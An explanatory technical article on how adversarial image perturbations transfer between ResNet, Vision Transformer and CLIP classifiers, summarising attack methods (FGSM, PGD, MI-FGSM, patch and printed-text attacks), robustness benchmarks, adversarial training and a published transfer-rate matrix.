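# Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Across ResNet, Vision Transformer and CLIP Image Classifiers

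## What are the three kinds of classifier, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". An adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can prepare an attack on another model without access to the target system, then try it on the target.

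Much of the early work on transfer used convolutional networks, of which ResNet is the standard example. Two newer kinds of classifier are the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches, and classifiers built on CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. A picture altered to fool one of these three kinds sometimes fools the others too, but the rate varies widely with the pair of models, the direction of the attack and the attack method. This variation comes partly from architecture, and also from how the models were trained and how researchers ran the experiments.

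### How a ResNet labels an image

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network slides a small window of learned weights, called a filter, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the results, and these sums form a new grid called a feature map. Each sum depends only on a small area of the picture, and the weights are the same at every position.

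ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, stacks dozens of such layers. The first layer has filters 7 pixels wide and halves the resolution to 112 by 112. After that, most of the filters that combine neighbouring positions are 3 by 3, and the maps shrink in stages to 7 by 7. As the maps shrink, each number in them summarises a larger part of the photograph. The network then averages each map to a single number (global average pooling), and a last layer turns the resulting list into 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs. A function called softmax converts these raw scores, known as logits, into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

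The "Res" in ResNet stands for "residual". A block of layers in a ResNet computes a correction $F(x)$ and adds it to the block's input $x$, so the output is $y = F(x) + x$. The path that carries $x$ around the layers is called a skip connection. He and colleagues introduced it because plain networks were getting worse as they got deeper. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had 28.54% error, compared with 27.94% for one with 18 layers. Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%.

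### How a Vision Transformer labels an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the sliding filters with the transformer, a design from language processing. The model cuts a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224×224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence.

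The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the "Base" size. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a mixture of the contents of all the tokens, using weights computed separately for each token. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner within a single layer, whereas a ResNet needs many layers to connect the two. After self-attention, a small network processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classification head computes the logits from the class token.

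A ResNet has local neighbourhoods built into its design, while a Vision Transformer has to learn nearly all of its spatial relations from examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, their accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, the Vision Transformers matched or beat the ResNets. An off-the-shelf Vision Transformer may therefore have had ten times as much training data as the ResNet it is compared with, or far more, so a gap between the two need not come from the patches.

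### How CLIP labels an image

OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that does the same for a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step took 32,768 image-caption pairs, computed the similarity of every image with every caption, and adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the matching pairs and lower that of all other pairs.

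Nothing in this training involves a fixed list of classes. To get a classifier, the user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentences through the text encoder. If $f$ is the image's vector and $t_i$ the vector for class $i$, the model measures the cosine of the angle between them and applies a softmax:

$$\cos(f,t_i)=\frac{f\cdot t_i}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert t_i\rVert}, \qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(\cos(f,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f,t_j)/\tau)}$$

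The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities separate. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), a paper on defending CLIP, gives 0.01 as the typical value. At that temperature, small differences in cosine produce large differences in probability. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with "dog", "wolf" and "fox". Dividing by 0.01 gives logits of 28, 25 and 20, and the softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 95%. An attacker can still change the label to "wolf" by closing the 0.03 gap in cosine between "dog" and "wolf".

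A classifier made this way is called zero-shot, because it has had no labelled examples of the task. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 (the 50-layer version), without using ImageNet's training images. The wording of the sentence also affects the result. Using the "photo of a" template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Strictly speaking, two experiments that use different sentences with CLIP are testing attacks on different classifiers.

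CLIP is a way of training, and its image encoder can have either of the architectures above. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three Vision Transformers. A comparison of "ResNet, ViT and CLIP" therefore mixes two variables, which a small grid pulls apart:

| | Trained on labelled images | Trained as CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet** | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder |
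| **Vision Transformer** | ViT-B/16 on ImageNet or a larger labelled set | CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder |

(ViT-B/16 is the Base size with 16-pixel patches.) Both rows of the right-hand column are in current use. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), for instance, pairs a CLIP that has a ViT-B/32 encoder with one that has a ResNet-50. However, CLIP's "ResNet-50" differs from He and colleagues' ResNet-50, because Radford and colleagues added blur to its downsampling and replaced the final averaging with a layer of attention.

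*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) deliberately fills in such a grid, using supervised and CLIP versions of both a Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Its choice of models was limited because few public CLIP models with ConvNeXt encoders had a transformer counterpart that matched them in accuracy, training data and size. Most attack studies have not tried to match their models this way, so separating the effects of training and architecture in their results takes care.

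### Budgets, aims and access

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 16/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Take a linear score, a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 1/255, the score rises by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size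 would typically shift it by only about 0.015, because most of the noise cancels out. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and that this also explains why attacks transfer.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the model under attack and can compute gradients through it. A gradient gives how quickly the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, rises or falls as each pixel value changes. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on one model, the source model, and applies it to another, the victim model, without querying the victim. Many papers call the source a "surrogate".

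An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. Untargeted attacks are easier. For example, making the victim mislabel a dog is easier than making it label the dog "teapot".

### FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM

Three update rules come up throughout the literature. All of them push the image towards higher loss $J(x, y)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ its correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step:

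$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This takes little compute, but it relies on the gradient at the original image staying accurate over the whole distance, which it often does not.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

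$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. The range depends on the budget and on the image format, which limits 8-bit images to values from 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). An early version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) changed each pixel value by 1 per step and used 20 iterations for a budget of 16. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started from random points inside the budget. PGD reached very similar losses from 100,000 different starts on the same image, which they took as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better.

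Here is a single PGD step on four pixel values, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 (both out of 255), partway through a run that began at a random point:

| Original | Before the step | Gradient | After moving by 2 | Allowed range | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 123 | +0.004 | 125 | 112 to 128 | 125 |
| 64 | 57 | −0.020 | 55 | 56 to 72 | 56 |
| 200 | 207 | −0.001 | 205 | 192 to 208 | 205 |
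| 252 | 254 | +0.300 | 256 | 244 to 255 | 255 |

The gradient in the bottom row is 75 times the one in the top row, but both values move by 2 before projection because the step uses only the gradient's sign. Projection then moves 55 back to the edge of the budget and 256 back to the largest value a pixel can hold.

PGD can also be used for defence. In adversarial training, PGD generates adversarial examples during training, and the model learns to label them correctly. A slightly robust model is one adversarially trained with only very small perturbations.

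For transfer, PGD has a weakness. Its steps follow the source model's gradients so closely that the result can exploit quirks which the victim does not share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared this to overfitting and proposed MI-FGSM, which keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x^t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x^t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

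The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so every iteration's gradient is on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over, and the step size is the budget divided by the number of iterations. The absolute gradients of the four values in the table sum to 0.325, so the third value's normalised gradient is about −0.003. If earlier iterations had left a total of +0.02 there and $\mu$ is 1, the new total is about +0.017. The weak negative gradient is too small to reverse the direction, so the value increases, whereas PGD decreased it.

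Dong and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on Inception v3, a convolutional network, and tested them on a 152-layer ResNet. FGSM fooled the source on 72.3% of images and the ResNet on 25.3%. The plain iterative attack, which is PGD without the random start, fooled the source every time but the ResNet on only 16.2% of images. MI-FGSM also fooled the source every time, and it fooled the ResNet on 35.6% of images. A stronger attack on the source can thus be a weaker attack on the victim, so white-box results don't reliably predict transfer rates.

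Each of the three attacks has a targeted version. The attacker replaces the correct label with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss. Some later targeted attacks also replace the usual loss with one that uses the target class's logit directly.

### Counting transfers

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, give a definition of the untargeted transfer rate that is easy to check. Take $m$ images that model $i$ and model $j$ both label correctly. Attack each one on model $i$, and count how many of the results model $j$ gets wrong:

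$$t_{i,j}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[C_j(A_i(x_k,y_k))\neq y_k\big]$$

Here $A_i$ is the attack on model $i$, $C_j$ is the label from model $j$, and the bracket equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack, the bracket equals 1 only when the label is the target class.

Suppose model $i$ labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, model $j$ labels 85 correctly, and both label the same 80 correctly. The experimenter alters those 80 to fool model $i$, and model $j$ mislabels 24 of the altered photographs. The transfer rate is 24/80, or 30%.

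Other papers calculate the transfer rate differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides by the number of examples that fooled the source. If the attack fooled model $i$ on 72 of the 80 photographs, including the 24 that fooled model $j$, the same experiment gives 24/72, or 33%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, divides the victim's errors by the total number of adversarial examples, and its formula does not require the victim to have classified the original images correctly. If the attack is run on all 100 photographs, and model $j$ still misclassifies the 15 it already had wrong plus one of the remaining five, it makes 24 + 15 + 1 = 40 errors, so the rate is 40%.

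This can distort real results. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, switching from the plain iterative attack to MI-FGSM, both run from a ResNet-50, raises the success rate against a Vision Transformer from 7.5% to 14.5%, but only from 39.7% to 40.6% against an adversarially trained model. When a better attack barely raises the score, most of that score probably comes from images the model mislabels anyway.

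Transfer also depends on which model is the source and which is the target. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues found that examples computed on a Big Transfer model, a ResNet with large-scale pre-training, fooled a large Vision Transformer 11.8% of the time, while examples computed on the Vision Transformer fooled the Big Transfer model 34.3% of the time. For each pair they tried FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack and reported the highest rate, so the figures hold only for those attacks. The choice of attack can change the rate greatly. In the benchmark, again with a ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, MI-FGSM fooled the Vision Transformer 14.5% of the time, while OPS, an attack that computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations, fooled it 90.6% of the time.

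### Success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attack's aim, so a high number is good for the attacker. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack, so a high number is good for the defender. Papers switch between the two, sometimes from one table to the next. Mahmood and colleagues report robust accuracy for white-box attacks and transfer rates for the rest. Their ImageNet Vision Transformers have 0.0% robust accuracy against white-box PGD, which means the attack fooled them on every image. The 11.8% above is a transfer rate for one of the same models. Reading both figures as success rates would wrongly suggest that PGD with full access never works and that a transfer attack does better.

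An attack's success rate equals 100% minus the model's accuracy under attack only if the attack is untargeted and the model labelled every test image correctly beforehand. Su and Balogh's tests of an undefended CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder show why the starting accuracy matters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, PGD at a budget of 4/255 cut CLIP's accuracy from 85.12% to 0.43%, so the attack caused most of the errors. On a set of aircraft photographs, CLIP labelled only 20.10% correctly without an attack, so about 80% would be mislabelled even if an attack had no effect.

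In a targeted attack, robust accuracy does not determine the success rate. If the attacker wants dogs classified as "teapot" but the model classifies every one as "wolf", robust accuracy and the targeted success rate are both zero.

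## With full access to the model, is any of the three harder to fool?

None of the three is harder to fool at the perturbation budgets most papers use. An attacker who has the weights can fool an undefended ResNet, Vision Transformer or CLIP classifier on almost every image. Differences appear at budgets of around 1/255 or less, where CLIP fails first.

### Six attacks at a large budget

In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues ran six untargeted white-box attacks on seven ImageNet models: two ordinary ResNets, two Big Transfer models and three Vision Transformers. The perturbation budget was 0.062 (about 16/255) for pixel values from 0 to 1. Each attack started from 1,000 images that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy before the attack was 100%.

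Three of the six attacks were FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM. The other three need a short introduction:

- C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, using a loss built from the gap between logits.
- APGD is PGD with an automatic step size, which it halves when the loss stops improving.
- BPDA is an attack for models whose gradients are missing or misleading. It swaps the troublesome layer for a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.

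The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column holds for each of its four attacks separately.

| Model | No attack (all images) | FGSM | BPDA | PGD, MI-FGSM, C&W, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.5 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0 | 18.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Big Transfer R50x1 | 79.9 | 28.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Big Transfer R152x4 | 85.3 | 60.9 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
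| ViT-L/16, 224-pixel images | 82.0 | 27.9 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16, 512-pixel images | 85.4 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 0.0 |

Four of the six attacks fooled every model on all 1,000 images, so the true rate at which they fail is very likely below about 0.3%.

Accuracy under BPDA never falls to zero, but this isn't evidence of resistance, because PGD fooled the same models every time. Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check whether self-attention was masking gradients that the other attacks could use, and it was not. Their supplement, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* (2021), reports that every operation in a Vision Transformer is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole model in the ordinary way.

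On CIFAR-10, at half the budget, the Vision Transformers still classified a few images correctly under some attacks. ViT-L/16 got 1.2% right under PGD and 5.9% under MI-FGSM, while the ResNets and Big Transfer models got none right. C&W and APGD reduced the Vision Transformers' accuracy to zero too. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that Vision Transformers add no security against an attacker with full access, although attacks computed on one kind of model often failed to transfer to another.

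### Why FGSM gives the wrong ranking

Testing with FGSM alone would lead to a different conclusion. In the ImageNet table, the larger Big Transfer model looks twice as robust as any Vision Transformer under FGSM, and the Vision Transformers look more robust than the ResNets. The effect is more extreme on CIFAR-10, where the Big Transfer model R101x3 still classified 85.2% of its images correctly under FGSM, the most of any model tested, but 0.0% under PGD.

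FGSM and PGD had the same budget, 0.031. They also moved the same total distance, because the supplemental material lists 20 steps of 0.00155 for PGD, which add up to 0.031. But PGD corrects its direction after every step, while FGSM keeps its first one.

Suppose the loss along FGSM's direction rises for the first third of the distance, far enough to change the label, and then falls again. FGSM goes the full distance, where the label is correct again, so the experimenter records that the image withstood the attack, even though a smaller step in the same direction would have changed the label. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so when it reaches the high point after six or seven steps, it changes direction to follow the new gradient.

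How often this happens depends on the shape of the loss around each image, which can vary a lot between models and datasets. The same R101x3 design, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), kept only 1.2% accuracy under FGSM. That was the lowest of the eight models, although the design had ranked highest on CIFAR-10. Because the ranking changes this much with the dataset, it is weak evidence about the architecture.

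A model's accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on its robustness. If the model still classifies 85% of images correctly under one attack but none under another, its robust accuracy is zero. This is why many later studies use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, the third looks for small perturbations, and the fourth uses queries instead of gradients. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

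### Where the differences appear

If every model fails a test completely, the results cannot be used to rank them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) used small perturbations instead. Under AutoAttack, its Vision Transformers reached 59.8% accuracy, while the convolutional networks reached at most 16.7%.

The Vision Transformer does have an advantage, but it disappears at a budget as large as Mahmood and colleagues' 16/255. Tests with very small changes measure how near the images lie to the model's decision boundary. They are a poor guide to what would happen if somebody uploaded an altered photograph, because an ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, and rounding would erase any change of less than half a unit.

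In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) noted that one earlier benchmark rated transformers as more robust than convolutional networks, whereas Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage. They attributed the disagreement to the different budgets used. Their benchmark of 55 models plots accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at just one, which makes it harder to pick a budget that happens to favour one side.

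### CLIP needs the smallest push

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) come close to covering all four combinations of architecture and training. They compared zero-shot CLIP classifiers with standard ImageNet classifiers of matching architecture on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each attack, they measured accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and the median, across images, of the smallest perturbation that worked.

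The second measure is the more useful here, because it does not depend on choosing a budget. The most precise figures come from DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Converted to units of 1/255, the medians are:

| Architecture | Standard classifier: median change | CLIP: median change | Standard: accuracy at 8/255 | CLIP: accuracy at 8/255 |
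|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.2% | 0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 9.3% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.02 | 0.23 | 3.7% | 0% |

Fooling a CLIP classifier took a change four to ten times smaller than fooling the standard model of the same architecture. Vision Transformers took a larger change to fool than ResNets, among both the CLIP and the standard models. But whether a model was CLIP or standard mattered more than its architecture, and a CLIP classifier with a Vision Transformer encoder was still easier to fool than a standard ResNet.

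The median covers all the images, and CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder labels only 59.9% of ImageNet correctly, against 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. If images that were misclassified from the start count as needing no change, CLIP's lower accuracy pulls down its median, which could account for some of the gap. The figures for CLIP also have only one significant digit, so the tenfold figure for ResNet-50 is only approximate.

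Rewording the class descriptions did not make CLIP harder to fool. Wang, Jia and colleagues built a version that learns its own prompts by gradient search, and it was about as fragile as the original. This makes sense if the weak point is the image encoder, since the attacker changes the image's vector and new prompts change only the text vectors compared with it.

Tests with PGD agree with the DeepFool figures. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, reports that ten iterations of PGD at 1/255 cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an undefended CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder from 85.12% to 0.74%. Su and Balogh's attack on the same kind of model allowed changes four times as large and left 0.43%, so nearly all the loss occurs at 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold. CLIP kept more of its accuracy on STL-10, which also has ten classes but larger images, falling from 96.40%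 to 11.0%.

CLIP with a ResNet encoder does no better. In *AGC* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder averaged 53.2% accuracy without an attack and 0.4% under PGD, across eight datasets of subjects such as pets, cars, aircraft and satellite images. The caption gives the budget as "ε = 1.0", which must mean 1/255 or something close to it, because on a scale from 0 to 1 it would let the attacker replace the whole image. With Vision Transformer encoders, CLIP averaged between 57.4% and 69.1% without an attack and 0.0% under attack at 4/255 with 100 iterations.

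Half of the images in Wang, Jia and colleagues' test needed a change of about 1/255 or more to fool a standard ViT-B/16. When changes are limited to about 1/255, a standard Vision Transformer still classifies many images correctly, but CLIP classifies almost none correctly.

### An attack on a single patch

Every attack so far has spread small changes over the whole image. In *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Akula and colleagues instead let the attacker change only a few square patches, but by any amount. The attacker's budget is the number of patches, and there is no $\epsilon$.

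The attack divides the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel. It picks the squares where the gradient is largest overall, then follows the gradient inside those squares until the label changes or the iterations run out. One square holds 256 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5%. Joshi and colleagues ran the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 squares. Accuracy in per cent was:

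| Model | No attack | 1 patch | 2 patches | 5 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 85.03 | 59.46 | 39.95 | 10.46 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.10 | 38.33 | 20.78 | 4.65 | 0.37 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 encoder | 66.83 | 1.48 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 encoder | 58.36 | 6.55 | 1.97 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

One patch reduced the accuracy of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder from 66.83% to 1.48%. CLIP kept about 2% of its original accuracy, compared with 70% for the standard Vision Transformer and 48% for the ResNet-50. CLIP's lower starting accuracy can't explain a drop of that size.

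Much smaller patches also worked on CLIP. With five squares of 4 by 4 pixels, 80 pixels in all, the attacker reduced the accuracy of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder to 7.62%. The standard Vision Transformer kept 68.23% and the ResNet-50 kept 46.88%.

Joshi and colleagues concluded from their full set of models that ResNets resist patches better than Vision Transformers do, although the top two rows of the table might suggest the opposite. A small DeiT model, a Vision Transformer with a different training recipe, kept 21.34% after one patch, well below the ResNet-50, while a modified 101-layer ResNet kept 54.53%. The spread among Vision Transformers is wider than the gap between the top two rows, so those rows are not enough to rank the two types. CLIP's position at the bottom is more certain, since all four of the original CLIP models in the study fell below 8% after one patch.

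### Steering CLIP to a chosen label

The attacks above are all untargeted, but CLIP was also an early subject of targeted attacks. In January 2021, a week after OpenAI presented the model, Stanislav Fort attacked it on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. He chose a target class and followed the gradient of its loss step by step, much as in an attack on any other classifier. CLIP typically gave the target class a probability above 90% within 100 steps.

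Fort's attacked images also fooled CLIP with class names he had not used to compute them. He altered a picture of an aeroplane until CLIP labelled it "frog", then replaced the list of class names with near-synonyms, and CLIP labelled the picture "toad". In another example, CLIP matched a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "deer" to the description "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The effect carried over much less reliably to long descriptions like this one.

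CLIP's design may explain this. The attack moves the image's vector towards the text vector for "frog", and the vector for "toad" points in a similar direction. A defender is therefore unlikely to undo an attack by rewording CLIP's labels afterwards. A standard ResNet or Vision Transformer has no text vectors, so it has no equivalent effect.

CLIP reads text in images, so it may classify an object by a label stuck on it rather than by what the object is. In a second experiment, reported in *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name onto all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The stickers raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but the same attack could still easily switch CLIP's prediction to a different class with small changes to the pixels. It also overrode both the picture and the writing when the sticker named a wrong class. When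 Fort restricted the attack to the sticker's own pixels, it often failed at the same budget, possibly just because the sticker covers so little of the image.

Fort's posts show that targeted attacks on CLIP are easy, but not whether they are easier than attacks on a ResNet or Vision Transformer. He attacked neither of those for comparison, and he published examples instead of success rates.

Wang, Jia and colleagues ran one targeted attack on all three kinds of classifier. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and printed its name on the image in several places, eight for ImageNet. The standard ImageNet models predicted the printed class at most 0.03% of the time. CLIP predicted it 40.42% of the time with a ResNet-50 encoder and 25.07% with ViT-B/16. The attack needs no gradients and does not limit pixel changes, so the result reflects CLIP's sensitivity to written text more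 than its response to small perturbations. It is not a substitute for comparing targeted PGD on the three.

### After adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the picture, because the models no longer all fall to zero. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four ImageNet classifiers for a study of human vision. All four had gone through adversarial training with three-step PGD at 4/255. Accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, with the attacks also at 4/255, was:

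| Model | AutoAttack | PGD, 100 iterations | No attack | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 45 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 74.7% | 87 million |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 198 million |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 63.9% | 79.7% | 197 million |

ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-101 by 7.5 points under AutoAttack, but it has almost twice as many parameters. It was also trained for longer (300 passes over the data), with a newer optimiser (AdamW instead of the simpler SGD) and more random alteration of the training images.

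The models in the bottom two rows are better matched. ConvNeXt-L is convolutional and Swin-L is a transformer that applies attention within local windows, but they are almost the same size and both had the longer schedule. The transformer leads by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, since with 1,000 images each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The 7.5-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of what architecture alone contributes. This doesn't prove that the difference came from training and size, because ConvNeXt-L is not a ResNet and Swin-L is not a plain Vision Transformer.

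Transformers also lead on other ImageNet benchmarks. Liu and colleagues, who supplied the weights for the ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 above, found that adversarial training worked much better on transformers than on convolutional networks. The top five models in *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit that ranks models under AutoAttack at 4/255, were all from the Vision Transformer family.

On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed. Mahmood and colleagues trained several models with a gentler form of adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the image crosses into a wrong class. At the strongest setting they tried, a 164-layer ResNet kept 44.5% accuracy under APGD, against 33.7% for ViT-B/16 and 33.6% for ViT-L/16. On CIFAR-100 the ResNet kept 27.2% and the best Vision Transformer 18.3%. These figures favour the ResNet, although Mahmood and colleagues described the two architectures as similarly robust.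 Vision Transformers are therefore not more robust in general, and their lead on ImageNet may depend on the larger dataset or on training recipes tuned for transformers.

Adversarial training also makes CLIP harder to fool, though the available results use smaller budgets. One method, FARE, fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial examples without labels. In *FPT-Noise*'s tests, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 1/255 from 0.74% to 47.15%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.12% to 79.15%. For a CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that FARE's accuracy across many datasets averages 48.53% without an attack and 27.83% under AutoAttack at 1/255. These averages are not directly comparable with the ImageNet figures above, because the datasets differ and the budget is a quarter of the size.

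## How often do untargeted attacks transfer between convolutional networks and Vision Transformers?

Basic untargeted attacks don't often transfer between convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. In a large study from 2021, attacks computed on convolutional networks fooled Vision Transformers between 8% and 27% of the time, and attacks in the other direction worked between 23% and 44% of the time. These rates were low mostly because the attacks were weak. By 2026, an attack computed on one ordinary ResNet-50 could fool a Vision Transformer on nine images out of ten.

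### The 2021 transfer matrix

Mahmood and colleagues tested every pair of the seven ImageNet models from their white-box experiments. For each pair, they used 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of about 16/255 and the best of FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, as described earlier. In the table, rows are victim models, columns are source models, and figures are percentages.

| Victim | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 (224) | ViT-L/16 (512) | Big Transfer R50x1 | Big Transfer R152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
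|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 90.9 | 28.0 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| ViT-L/16 (224) | 89.1 | – | 43.4 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 18.8 | 22.1 |
| ViT-L/16 (512) | 39.6 | 64.5 | – | 11.8 | 13.5 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Big Transfer R50x1 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 34.3 | – | 28.0 | 55.3 | 54.1 |
| Big Transfer R152x4 | 27.4 | 26.9 | 26.3 | 24.9 | – | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 28.4 | 24.7 | 15.1 | – | 89.4 |
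| ResNet-152 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 86.7 | – |

(One passage of the paper swaps sources and victims, but the caption and the rates quoted in the text fit this reading.)

Vision Transformers were usually better sources of transferable attacks than convolutional networks, and harder to fool. The pair mentioned earlier, with 11.8% in one direction and 34.3% in the other, is typical. On average, attacks made on Big Transfer models fooled Vision Transformers about 10% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded about 33% of the time. For ResNets, the averages were 24% and 37%.

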